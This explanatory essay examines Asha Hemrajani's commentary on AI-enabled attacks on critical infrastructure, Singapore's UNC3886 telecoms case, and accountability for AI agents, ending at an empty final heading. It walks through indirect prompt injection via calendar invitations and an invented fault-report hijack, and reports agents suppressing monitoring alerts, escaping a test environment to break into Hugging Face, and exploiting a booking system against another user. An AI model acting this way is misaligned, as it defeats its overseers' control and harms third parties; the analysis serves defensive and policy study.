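# Asha Hemrajani on AI-enabled cyber threats and critical infrastructure

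## Who is Asha Hemrajani, and what has she written about AI and critical infrastructure?

Asha Hemrajani is a researcher in Singapore who writes about the security of digital infrastructure: mobile networks, undersea cables, the public registries that network defenders consult and, more recently, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that organisations are connecting to their networks. She is a Senior Fellow at the Centre of Excellence for National Security, part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a think tank and graduate school within Nanyang Technological University. Electricity, water, banking and telephone services depend on computer networks that outsiders can attack. AI can make those attacks faster, and AI systems connected to the networks give attackers new targets. Hemrajani writes about both problems, mostly from the point of view of a small state that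 relies on technology and information from abroad.

She came to the subject as an engineer. Her RSIS staff profile lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Lafayette College and a career in network engineering, strategy and regulation across mobile communications, domain names and cybersecurity. She also sat on the board of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which GovWare's conference biography, *Asha Hemrajani*, describes as a non-profit that manages and coordinates internet resources worldwide. ICANN works with companies, engineers, governments and user groups to oversee the system that turns a website's name into the numerical address of a machine. Her background shows in her choice of topics, since much of her writing is about shared equipment, such as cables and registries, that many countries use but few control.

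### Her writing, 2023 to 2026

Most of Hemrajani's relevant work appeared in RSIS Commentary, a series of short pieces for policy readers. RSIS prints a notice on each piece that the views are the authors', not RSIS's.

The earliest relevant piece is *The Case for Open RAN* (September 2023), about building the radio part of a mobile network from components with published interfaces so that an operator can mix suppliers. A policy report on the security of Singapore's submarine cables came out in May 2024. In August 2024, RSIS published *The Use of AI in Terrorism*, on a subject outside Hemrajani's usual field of networks. A commentary, *Securing Singapore's Undersea Cables*, followed in February 2025.

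In September 2025, Hemrajani and Davis Zheng, then a research assistant at her centre, published *The CVE Funding Crisis* (Hemrajani and Zheng, 2025). It considered what would follow for Singapore and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) if the United States stopped funding Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public registry that gives each known software flaw a unique identifier. The original did not mention AI. RSIS included a revised version, *The CVE Defunding Scare*, among the selected essays in its annual review (RSIS, 2026). The revision adds a paragraph according to which adversaries can now use AI to scan for, test and exploit a new flaw within hours.

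Her main text on AI came a month after the first version of the CVE piece. In *Who's Accountable When AI Agents Go Rogue?*, Hemrajani and Monteiro (2025) argued that AI agents are targets for attackers as well as tools, and asked who is accountable for the harm they cause. Ian Monteiro is the founder and chief executive of Image Engine, which organises the GovWare cybersecurity conference in Singapore. The Business Times printed the commentary on 21 October 2025, the same day as Hemrajani's GovWare session on underwater infrastructure, and RSIS republished it six days later.

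On 8 April 2026, Hemrajani, Pollari and Lim (2026) published *Developing Capacity for Cyber Defence*, which draws lessons for Singapore from Finland's use of reservists and volunteers. Esa Pollari is a technologist and Finnish reservist, and Eddie Lim is head of outreach at RSIS. The piece does not mention AI.

She has also written about other AI topics, including diplomacy, deepfakes and decisions about nuclear weapons, and in October 2023 she spoke at GovWare on whether AI helps or harms cybersecurity. But she makes her published case about AI and critical infrastructure mainly in one short commentary and one added paragraph, both written with co-authors.

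She seems to have published nothing newer, at least up to mid-2026. RSIS's list of its 2026 publications, which runs to 9 July, has no commentary by her after the Finland piece. Its separate list of outside publications, which runs to mid-June, has nothing by her after a July 2025 op-ed on scam centres in Myanmar, written with Liu WeiYi. Neither list has a piece by her on generative AI in telecoms networks. The dates affect how one should read her, because her last published words on AI and cyberattack came about three months before reports that Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws. David Sun of The Straits Times recounts those April 2026 reports in *Operators of critical services in S’pore must urgently raise defences* (2026).

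### The basic concepts

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act covers specific computer systems that the authorities have designated as necessary for essential services, known as critical information infrastructure (CII). The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) regulates their owners. Sun lists the 11 CII sectors: energy, water, banking and finance, healthcare, government, media, info-communications (which includes telecoms operators), security and emergency services, aviation, maritime, and land transport. The designation applies to the system, not the whole company, so an intruder can be inside a telecoms operator's network without having reached the machines that run its phone service.

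A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or firmware (the code built into a device) that an attacker can exploit. Usually a researcher who finds one sends proof of it to MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE programme, or to another body that assigns CVE numbers. Hemrajani and Zheng note that CSA is one of these bodies. The flaw then receives a public entry, so administrators can check whether they use the affected product and install the maker's fix, known as a patch. Attackers can read the same entry and try to exploit the flaw before it is patched. According to the paragraph on AI in the revised CVE essay, this may now take them only hours.

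A zero-day is a flaw that was unknown until someone exploited it and for which no patch exists, so defenders cannot race to fix it before attackers use it. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, compared it to a new key that nobody else had found. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Operation Cyber Guardian Engagement*, Teo (2026) addressed the people who had worked on the response to the telecoms case described below. Her speech is the second main official source on that case.

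Zero-days are a typical weapon of an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled and well-resourced group that seeks long-term, hidden access to a network. An APT may spend months learning how a network fits together, whereas a criminal gang that encrypts a company's files wants its victim to notice quickly and pay. Many APTs work for states, which Teo attributes to the severity of the damage they can do.

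The debate often refers to generative AI and AI agents. Generative AI produces text, code, images or sound on request, such as a convincing email, and a person decides what to do with the result. An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out in other systems with little human input. In a version of their commentary for the newspaper BusinessWorld, Hemrajani and Monteiro add that agents often work for extended periods and alongside other agents. CSA similarly defines agents as AI capable of independent reasoning, multi-step planning and autonomous execution, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's (2026) summary of the agency's annual review of the threat landscape.

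The same summary groups the security questions by whether AI is a "threat, tool and target". Attackers use it, defenders use it, and an organisation that installs it has one more system to protect. Hemrajani's paragraph in the CVE essay is about AI as a threat, and most of the commentary on agents is about AI as a target.

### UNC3886 and Operation Cyber Guardian

Telecoms connects Hemrajani's interest in infrastructure with Singapore's recent experience. On 18 July 2025, K. Shanmugam, the Coordinating Minister for National Security, disclosed that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. He gave no further details, to protect the operation against the group. Teo recalled that residents at an event in her constituency that weekend asked her whether Singapore was really under attack, and how anyone could tell.

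Security researchers already knew of the group. The Record's *Singapore says China-linked hackers targeted telecom providers in major spying campaign* describes it as a China-linked espionage group. Google has connected it with custom backdoors (hidden ways back into a system) on network equipment, including Juniper routers. Researchers also associate it with break-ins through Fortinet and VMware products at defence, government, technology and telecoms organisations. Beijing has repeatedly denied conducting cyber espionage abroad. In its official account of February 2026, Singapore named the group but did not link it to a country.

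That account came on 9 February 2026, nearly seven months after the first announcement. CSA's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026), issued with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), identified the targets as the country's four major operators: M1, SIMBA Telecom, Singtel and StarHub. It called the campaign deliberate, targeted and well planned.

CSA gave two examples of the group's methods, with little technical detail. In one, the group used a zero-day to bypass a perimeter firewall, which separates an operator's network from the outside, and enter the network. In the other, it used rootkits, programs that hide themselves and other malicious software while giving the intruder lasting administrator-level access. Rootkits also switch off security features such as anti-virus software, so defenders could not rely on their ordinary alarms and had to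 run comprehensive checks across the networks.

The intruders took a small amount of technical data, which CSA believes was mainly about the networks. Teo said it would probably help them understand the networks, which suggests they were preparing for something further. CSA found no evidence that they had accessed or removed customer records or interrupted phone or internet services.

It is harder to tell how deep the group got, because the official wording varies. In February, CSA wrote that the group gained "limited access to critical systems" in one instance, and Teo spoke of access to "a few critical systems". Baker McKenzie's summary of CSA's June report describes access to "peripheral areas of critical systems". In all three accounts, the group reached critical systems but did not get far enough to disrupt services.

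The operators noticed the activity first and told IMDA and CSA. The response, Operation Cyber Guardian, involved more than 100 defenders from six government agencies, including the armed forces' Digital and Intelligence Service and the Internal Security Department, alongside the operators' own staff. CSA calls it the country's largest coordinated response to a cyber incident. It had run for more than eleven months by the February statement, so it must have begun by early March 2025, at least four months before the public heard of the group. The defenders closed the access points they had found and extended monitoring of the networks. According to Teo, this was also the first real use of a classified 2020 plan that sets out what public bodies and private companies should each do in such an attack.

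Teo said the threat was potentially more serious than two earlier attacks, the 2018 theft of more than 1.5 million records from the health group SingHealth and a 2014 breach of the foreign ministry's systems. The earlier attackers were after information, whereas UNC3886 targeted systems that deliver a service. Teo said that if the attack had gone far enough, it could one day have let the group cut off telecoms or the internet, affecting banking, transport and medical care. She said the operation had limited the attackers "for now" and that she expected them to try to regain a foothold.

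In September 2025 Hemrajani and Zheng wrote that UNC3886 "tried to attack" critical infrastructure in Singapore and other countries, a cautious reading of the little that Shanmugam had disclosed. They kept the phrase in their January 2026 revision. Three weeks later, in February, CSA reported that the group had got in, stayed hidden and left with data. In the Finland commentary of April 2026, Hemrajani and colleagues instead described an "intrusion" into four operators. That may go slightly too far, since CSA said that all four were targets and that the group entered "some parts" of telecoms networks, but did not confirm a successful entry at each. In June 2026 CSA (2026) called the same events an "attempted cyber intrusion", which is hard to reconcile with its own February account.

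Hemrajani and Zheng cite UNC3886 as a reason the CVE registry matters. But the only route of entry that CSA has described, in the February disclosure, was a zero-day, and a registry cannot list a flaw that only the attacker knows about. It becomes useful afterwards, when other owners of the same firewall need to find out that they are exposed.

The official account reports no use of AI in this intrusion. Neither the February statement nor Teo's speech mentions AI. CSA's June release discusses attackers' use of AI at length, but not in its passage on UNC3886. Shanmugam came closest to linking the two in May 2026, when he warned that state-linked groups were integrating AI into their operations and also mentioned UNC3886. According to Sun's report, he was describing what such groups are doing now and did not attribute the 2025 break-in to AI. The authorities have withheld most of the technical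 detail, so some use of AI remains possible, but nobody has produced evidence of it, and Hemrajani has not claimed any. In the revised CVE essay, the paragraph on AI comes directly before the one on UNC3886, so a hurried reader could take the second as an example of the first, but the essay does not link them.

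## How does AI change attacks on critical networks and their defence?

Hemrajani has published little on this question. In October 2025 she and Monteiro wrote that "the time needed to exploit vulnerabilities is shrinking", but they gave no figure and cited no evidence. In January 2026 she and Zheng added a paragraph to their CVE essay that put the time at hours. The only defensive use of AI that Hemrajani and Monteiro name is fraud detection.

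Her fullest account of harmful uses of AI is probably her 2024 article on deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that AI makes or alters to look genuine. It appeared in Home Team Academy's *Home Team Journal*, which serves Singapore's police and other home affairs staff. She describes criminals who pose as a victim's friend on a video call to get the victim to transfer money, and others who use fake video to pass identity checks when opening a bank account online. The article doesn't discuss breaking into networks. Its nearest example is a study of fake radar images that an attacker could feed into a ship's navigation system, so that the crew sees vessels that are not there or misses real ones. Her reference list includes an unpublished 2024 report she wrote for RSIS, *Cyber and Information Threats in the Age of AI*, so her analysis may go further than her published work shows.

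Hemrajani does not seem to have published her 2023 GovWare talk on AI, so most of the evidence for and against her claim comes from Singapore's government and the incidents it cites.

### Where AI helps an attacker

Intruders attacking a telecoms operator usually learn about the company and its staff, deceive someone or exploit a flaw to get in, and then move through the network towards the machines they want. The evidence that AI helps them is stronger for some of these stages than for others.

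The evidence is weakest for attackers using AI to research an operator's staff. CSA's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (15 April 2026) warns of automated reconnaissance, but is referring to tools that look for exposed machines. A language model could easily summarise public information about an operator's engineers, so this use is plausible, though CSA gives no case of it.

Deceptive messages are better documented. In its June release, CSA described attackers who use AI to write convincing phishing messages in bulk, clone voices and build tools that get around multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told Parliament on 5 May about a 2024 case in which criminals impersonated a company's finance chief on a video call and got an employee to transfer $25.6 million. Hemrajani's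 deepfake article covers the same kind of deception, but someone breaking into a critical network would seek a password or remote access instead of money.

But CSA received about 4,800 reports of phishing attempts in 2025, 21% fewer than the roughly 6,100 in 2024. The drop is some evidence against the view that phishing has simply surged in the country because AI makes deception easier. It does not prove that AI-written lures fail, since people are unlikely to report a message that has fooled them.

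AI's clearest contribution is in finding software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of high-severity flaws, some in major operating systems and web browsers, according to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026). This matters most for zero-days, such as the one UNC3886 used. If a model can find unknown flaws cheaply, more groups can afford to break in this way, and whoever finds a flaw before it is in the public registry has a head start.

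The attacker then has to turn the flaw into an exploit, a working means of attack. CSA warned in April that attackers with AI can do this within hours of a flaw's publication, although it had seen no sign yet of anyone misusing frontier models, the most advanced available. By June, CSA could report that attackers had misused OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, to breach development pipelines, which programmers use to build and release software.

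The best example of AI helping an attacker move inside a network is an attempted breach of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, documented by the security firm Dragos. Teo (2026), in *Keynote address by Minister Josephine Teo*, described it in July to specialists in operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. The attacker knew nothing about OT and used commercial AI tools that were not the most sophisticated. The attacker used them to enter the utility's office network, identify a server linked to the control system, study the manufacturer's documentation and generate login credentials for an automated attack. The attack failed, but AI supplied much of the expertise the attacker lacked.

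MDDI also gave the example of PROMPTFLUX, from a 2025 Google report. This malware has an AI model rewrite parts of its code during an attack so that security software does not recognise it.

Teo also said that sophisticated attackers are using AI to do greater harm, and gave the example of an attack in Poland in late December 2025. The attacker targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms, a combined heat and power plant and a manufacturing company, but did not affect electricity generation. Teo did not describe any use of AI in the attack. It is evidence that one attacker can coordinate action across many sites, which is worrying whether or not AI was involved.

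In May 2026, MDDI had not yet seen AI agents run a whole campaign on their own, but said this was a matter of time. Models have improved since then.

### How much time has AI taken away?

Several official figures bear on Hemrajani's claim about shrinking time, but they measure different things.

| Date (2026) | Source | What has become faster | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hemrajani and Zheng | Scanning for, testing and exploiting a new flaw | No figure | Hours |
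| 15 April | CSA | Identifying flaws and engineering exploits | Months | Hours |
| 5 May | MDDI | Finding flaws that experts used to detect by hand | Weeks | Hours, sometimes minutes |
| 30 June | CSA | Carrying out an attack | Days | Hours |
| 22 July | Teo | Defenders' security testing | Months | Days |

All of them are consistent with her claim, but none comes with data or a method, and in April CSA qualified its figure with "reportedly". The government could not have tested Mythos itself. MDDI told Parliament that it had no access to the model, which Anthropic had released only to a limited set of partners, and that it was judging the risk from published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI companies.

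The drop from months to hours is good evidence of what Singapore's regulator believed when it wrote its advice, but weaker evidence of how long an attack on a real operator takes, because finding a flaw in a program is only part of an attack. UNC3886 also had to stay hidden and learn its way around unfamiliar networks.

MDDI also saw Mythos as part of a continuum, not as a single model that had changed everything. It said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable cyber capabilities and was more widely available, and it expected open-source models to catch up within months. If that is right, restricting access to one model gives defenders little extra time. The figures in the table probably understate how quickly an attacker with current tools can find flaws, because they all date from before August 2026 and companies have released stronger models since.

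### What defenders can do with the same tools

A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the owner. CSA says in its advisory that such models can analyse large bodies of code, spot subtle logic errors, judge whether a flaw is exploitable, and suggest a repair. It also recommends continuous AI-assisted scanning for weak passwords and badly configured systems, and an accurate inventory of equipment, since a scanner will miss a machine that nobody has listed. MDDI said most breaches begin at an unmanaged asset, such as a forgotten system still reachable from the internet.

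Operators have one advantage over attackers, because they can give the model their own code, network diagrams and settings, which an outsider must first steal. The technical data that UNC3886 took was probably of this sort.

CSA recommends catching intruders who are already inside a network with machine-learning systems that learn how the network normally behaves and flag departures from it. An attack that advances faster than a person could work also suggests that software is driving it, though a group that moves slowly would not give this sign. Detection is harder in industrial systems. Teo said that most OT environments are opaque and send defenders no alerts, so an intruder may have been there for weeks before someone notices that operations seem wrong. An AI detector is of little use at a site that doesn't collect data for it to examine.

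AI can also help security teams, which often receive more alerts than they can read, by ranking the alerts so that people look at the most serious first. Hemrajani's deepfake article cites a BBC test of FakeCatcher, Intel's deepfake detector, which caught the fakes but also labelled authentic videos as fake. She calls such tools "not foolproof" and expects a perpetual game of catch-up with the forgers. A detector on a phone network can also raise false alarms. Too many of them waste the security team's time, but if engineers make the detector less sensitive, it will miss more intruders.

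### Why patching lags behind

Finding a flaw sooner helps a defender only if someone fixes it. Teo said that with AI the bottleneck has moved "from discovery to action".

Telecoms networks are harder to patch than an office laptop, which may need only an overnight restart. An operator has to keep calls, data and emergency numbers running all the time, on equipment from several makers that must still work together after one of them changes its software. Engineers therefore try a patch on a test system, wait for a quiet period and install it on a few machines before the rest. Industrial systems are even harder to patch, because the computers that open valves or switch power lines can stay in service for decades, sometimes with software that its maker no longer supports, and stopping them may mean stopping the plant. Teo acknowledged that operators cannot patch some systems immediately and need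 other protection in the meantime.

By speeding up attackers, AI can leave a network exposed even if its operator patches as quickly as before. Suppose a maker publishes a flaw and its patch on the same day, and an operator needs 30 days to test and install the patch. If attackers need 45 days to build an exploit, the operator patches in time. If AI cuts their work to one day, the network is exposed for 29 days. MDDI told Parliament that attackers can now exploit flaws faster than traditional patching cycles can address them.

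Patching too quickly can also disrupt service. A faulty patch in the core of a phone network could cut off customers, which UNC3886 never did. CSA advises owners to treat critical patches as urgent incidents, shorten approvals and automate installation where feasible, but to test compatibility first in an isolated environment. When a member of Parliament asked about patching timelines, MDDI pointed to staged rollouts and pre-tested rollback procedures, but did not say how fast patching should be.

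When a patch has to wait, other measures in the April advisory matter more. An operator can divide its network into segments so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the next, remove unnecessary internet-facing services, and limit each account to the access its user's job requires. These steps do not require knowing the flaw, so they also offer some protection against zero-days.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

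Attackers need only one way in, and many of them do not care what they break, while defenders have to repair a long list of flaws without interrupting service. AI helps both sides find flaws faster, but it helps less with the testing and scheduling that only defenders have to do. It also lets more people carry out attacks, as the Monterrey case suggests. In remarks Sun reported in May, Shanmugam said that attackers were using AI to make attacks on Singapore cheaper and faster, and called telecoms a "high-value target". Teo noted that private operators rarely have the resources to match a state-backed adversary.

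AI could favour defenders because they can use it earlier than attackers. A software maker can use AI to find flaws in a product before selling it, and each repair protects every later customer. An AI company can also give defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, though this mostly helps the chosen partners, and Singapore's government was not among them. Small security teams may gain the most. Teo said that AI had put detection and response within reach of defenders who previously lacked them, and that the question now was "who moves faster".

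Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on the part of the infrastructure. New software should become harder to break into if its makers test it with AI. That does little for old equipment in a telephone exchange or a water plant, where the advantage depends on how long repairs take. Attackers probably have the advantage there for now. This judgement is tentative because most of the evidence comes from a government that wants operators to hurry, and it includes no count of the attacks that AI has enabled or stopped.

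Hemrajani has not taken a side in print. Her most relevant argument on the defenders' bottleneck is in the Finland commentary, where she and her colleagues wrote that Singapore has to sustain its defence over time as well as prevent attacks, and that this requires trained people who can join an operator's response in a crisis. If AI finds flaws faster than an operator's engineers can fix them, the case for a reserve of such people is stronger, although she does not make that connection.

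## Who is responsible when an AI agent in critical infrastructure causes harm?

An operator short of engineers may hand some engineering work to AI agents, which an attacker can then try to control. Hemrajani and Monteiro discussed this risk in their October 2025 commentary.

### The commentary's argument

Hemrajani and Monteiro start from an experiment in which researchers took over an AI assistant with a calendar invitation. They conclude that AI systems are targets as well as tools for attackers. An agent that can read messages, open files and change settings is useful to whoever controls it.

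Agents also widen the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to enter or influence a system. An agent exchanges information with company software, staff and other agents, and a malicious agent can use the same interfaces as a legitimate one. The threats they list are impersonation, data theft and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads so that it acts for the attacker. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart.

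They argue that older defences suit agents badly because those defences assume predictable software. An agent may reach the same goal by a different route each day, so an unusual action is not necessarily a sign of attack. They want security that adapts to context, with human oversight and a clear procedure for escalating problems to a person. They also think "zero trust", which means checking every request, even those from inside the network, needs rethinking. They don't explain why, but one reason may be that an agent with valid credentials can pass these checks while following an attacker's instructions.

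CSA and FAR.AI (2025) reached a similar view in *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper published the same month. According to a summary by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, conventional controls are necessary for agents but not sufficient. Hemrajani and Monteiro stress that these controls are insufficient and say less about the need for them, though an operator with weak passwords should probably fix those before buying adaptive controls.

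They also want oversight to match an agent's degree of autonomy, since treating a simple script like a self-directing system puts controls in the wrong place. This is sensible, but oversight also has to depend on the possible harm. A script that closes a valve on a timer can do a lot of damage with almost no autonomy, while an agent that plans its own research and drafts a report has plenty of autonomy but can do little damage.

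Finally, they ask who should be responsible when an agent causes harm. They warn that adversaries may exploit unclear boundaries. They call for "shared accountability models" for boards, chief information security officers and regulators, but do not propose one.

The text circulated in several versions, including *Safeguarding autonomy in AI systems* in The Jakarta Post (Hemrajani and Monteiro, 2025). Their BusinessWorld version has almost the same wording on autonomy and accountability as the RSIS text, but differs in much of the rest. It leaves out the calendar experiment and cites UNC3886 as an example of adversaries who try to exploit trusted enterprise platforms. Hemrajani and Monteiro draw only an analogy between this example and AI agents, writing that "similar risks" will arise as agents become part of operations.

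The BusinessWorld version is more specific about technical risks. It adds the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from or relies on, and calls for deeper testing of how AI systems interact. It also says many agentic systems were not built with security in mind. It ends by recommending cooperation within ASEAN and praising GovWare as a place to arrange it. Readers may want to discount that praise, given Monteiro's role in the conference, but the praise doesn't affect the argument about agents.

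### The calendar experiment

Hemrajani and Monteiro do not name the experiment, but their description matches the one in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a 2025 paper by Nassi, Cohen and Yair on assistants that run on Google's Gemini models. In the paper's scenario, an attacker who knows a user's email address sends an invitation, email or shared document containing a hidden instruction. Nothing happens until the user asks the assistant an ordinary question, such as what meetings are coming up. The assistant then reads the hidden text and follows it as an instruction, using the permissions the user has given it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never deals with the assistant directly.

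Nassi and colleagues attacked only their own accounts. They got the assistants to delete calendar events, turn on a boiler, open windows, start a video stream and send out meeting titles and email subject lines. The commentary's retelling is slightly loose in mentioning access to files. The closest match in the paper is a file that the assistant downloaded to a phone.

The researchers count 14 attack scenarios but did not run all of them as separate attacks. They took a disinformation case from an earlier blog post and described phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of attacks they had shown.

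The most useful finding for an infrastructure operator may be how the instruction spread. Google had kept the assistant's specialised agents apart, so only a coordinating model could start them. But the calendar agent passed what it had read to the coordinating model, which then called the agent that controls the home. Separating agents gives limited protection if the output of one becomes the input of another.

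The researchers adapted a method from car security to rate the danger. They scored each scenario's impact by its worst effect on money, daily operations, safety or privacy. They scored likelihood by averaging six factors, such as the equipment and expertise an attacker would need. They reported that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, although only ten of the 14 ratings they list are that high, which is 71%. The ratings are based on the researchers' own judgement rather than a count of real attacks.

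Nassi and colleagues informed Google in February 2025. Google added software to detect injected instructions, confirmation steps for sensitive actions and stricter handling of links. It called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's products. The researchers estimated that a combination of defences would reduce every risk to medium or lower, but they based this on rescoring the threats, not on repeating the attacks.

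All of this concerned private individuals and their homes. The commentary extends the concern to critical infrastructure without citing an attack on an agent in a power company or a phone network. This is still reasonable, because any agent that reads text from outsiders and can act on it has the same weakness. The harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

### What the proposed controls would catch

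Hemrajani and Monteiro say briefly that operators should block risky requests, prevent AI applications from leaking data, detect unapproved agents and govern non-human identities (NHIs). NHIs are the accounts or credentials that programs and AI agents, rather than people, use to access systems. For NHIs, they name access control, guardrails and traceability. They don't explain how these would work in practice, so here is an invented example.

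Suppose a telecoms operator uses an agent to manage faults. The agent reads alarms and fault reports, restarts equipment, reroutes traffic and sends technical details to repair contractors. An attacker who has taken over a contractor's account files a fault report, which the agent reads as part of its normal work. The report contains a hidden instruction to send out the settings of nearby routers and then shut down a backup link.

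| Control (illustration) | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking risky requests | The shutdown, if the operator has classed it as risky | A harmful command that looks routine, such as a restart at a busy hour |
| Preventing data leaks | Router settings sent to an unknown address | The same settings in a reply to the contractor's account, and the shutdown |
| Detecting unsanctioned agents | Nothing, because the operator approved this agent | The whole attack |
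| Access control | Any action beyond the agent's permissions, such as changing links in another region | Misuse of the permissions that the agent needs for its work |
| Guardrails | The shutdown, if a fixed rule protects backup links or requires an engineer's approval | Harm that no rule covers, or that a hurried engineer approves |
| Traceability | Nothing at the time | The attack itself, though the logs could later connect the shutdown to the fault report |

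Access control and guardrails are the most dependable defences here, because they can limit the damage even if no one recognises the hostile text. They also make the agent less useful, since an operator gains little from an agent that has to call an engineer before every restart.

Traceability matters most for deciding who was responsible, though it does not prevent harm. Without logs, the operator may be unable to tell whether the agent made a mistake, followed a planted instruction or did what an employee had asked. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the logs. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI had found agents inside the company able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

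Suppose the shutdown succeeds and customers lose their phone service when the main link later fails. The attacker is to blame but may never be caught. The contractor let its account be stolen, the operator's engineers gave the agent its permissions, and the board approved its use. One company may have built the agent and another the model inside it. Hemrajani and Monteiro's list of boards, security chiefs and regulators leaves out the contractor and both AI companies. Regulators can answer for weak rules, but they did not run the agent.

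Their proposal also leaves open what the parties would share. Accountability usually means having to explain what happened and put it right, and several parties can have that duty at once. Liability is a legal duty to pay, so if it is shared, someone has to divide the loss. Sharing accountability could even make matters worse if each party assumes another is checking the agent. A short commentary can't be expected to settle the law of liability, but without a rule for dividing the loss, its call for shared accountability gives an operator little to act on.

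### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's agencies have since answered part of the question. *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025), published on 22 October 2025, the day after the commentary first appeared, offered practical advice on securing agents and invited comments until the end of December. The advice is for system owners, and the system owner in the example is the telecoms operator.

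IMDA addressed responsibility further in a framework for organisations that deploy agents, which the government announced on 22 January in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework's principle is that humans are ultimately accountable, according to the *Resource Library* of the AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary that sets AI standards with industry.

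The framework addresses some of what the commentary left open. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* reports that it recommends chains of accountability covering everyone involved with an agent, inside and outside the organisation. A legal briefing on Mondaq explains that organisations should divide duties among their own teams and agree them with outside parties by contract. The framework also ties each agent's identity to a person or department that authorises it, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. In the telecoms example, this would let investigators use the logs to trace the shutdown to a named department.

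The framework also addresses the weakness of using autonomy alone to decide how much oversight an agent needs. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the framework calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, so oversight also depends on an action's consequences. Human approval can fail because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine recommends. IMDA added case studies on automation bias and third-party agents in a May 2026 update, which Baker McKenzie (2026) summarised.

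Contracts can divide a loss between an operator and its supplier, but a water utility may have little bargaining power against a large AI company, which could refuse to accept any liability. Customers who lose their service are not parties to that contract. The framework is a best-practice guide, according to CMS, so it does not oblige anyone to compensate them.

In October 2026 IMDA added a testing kit that helps organisations check which tools an agent uses, what information it reads, what decisions it makes and whether it keeps within its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). IMDA consulted more than 20 companies, including Singtel, one of the four operators that UNC3886 targeted. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step process that starts with identifying risks and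 designing tests.

A telecoms operator could use the kit to test an agent with hostile instructions planted in mock fault reports before giving it access to the live network. After an accident, the test records would also be evidence of what the operator knew. But a test covers only the cases that someone thought to try, and IMDA said at the launch that operators need several safeguards (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026).

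Singapore has so far responded mostly with advice, apart from the duties that the Cybersecurity Act already places on CII owners. A week before the kit's launch, the government was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The government had no reports of an unsupervised agent attacking its agencies, which may be one reason it has not hurried.

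### California's suit against OpenAI

The commentary's title refers to agents that "go rogue", but its one detailed example is an agent that somebody hijacked. In several incidents in 2026, nobody had hijacked the agent. Chee describes an agent in Australia whose user wanted a place in a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list.

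The most serious dispute of this kind is about Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Boone reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. An organisation that keeps a careful register of its own agents' identities would still be exposed to an outside agent using stolen credentials.

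California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office rejects "rogue" AI as an explanation for the attack. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The office also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. On this view, a developer that knows its agents behave unpredictably has more reason to contain them, and their unpredictability does not excuse it.

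OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

A ruling in California's lawsuit against OpenAI may not settle how to divide liability for harm caused by an AI agent. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. It wants the court to change OpenAI's practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. OpenAI also both built the models and ran the tests, so the court does not need to divide blame between a supplier and a customer.

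In the telecoms example, the main difficulty is dividing responsibility between the operator and its supplier, and the state's reasoning about foreseeability would count against both. Nassi and colleagues had published their paper by August 2025, and CSA's guidance on agents followed in October. After that, neither could easily claim that a planted instruction was a surprise. Foreseeability helps identify who should have taken precautions, but it does not determine how much each should pay.

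California and Singapore also focus on different parties. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objects to making the public pay to protect itself from a developer's unsafe experiments. Singapore's guidance is mainly for the organisations that use agents, and Hemrajani and Monteiro's list of responsible parties fits that approach. Singapore can regulate its own telecoms operators, but the company that trained the model may be abroad and harder to hold to account. Leaving developers off the list is therefore a serious gap, especially since Hemrajani so often writes about a small state's dependence on foreign technology.

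## What does she recommend for Singapore and Southeast Asia?

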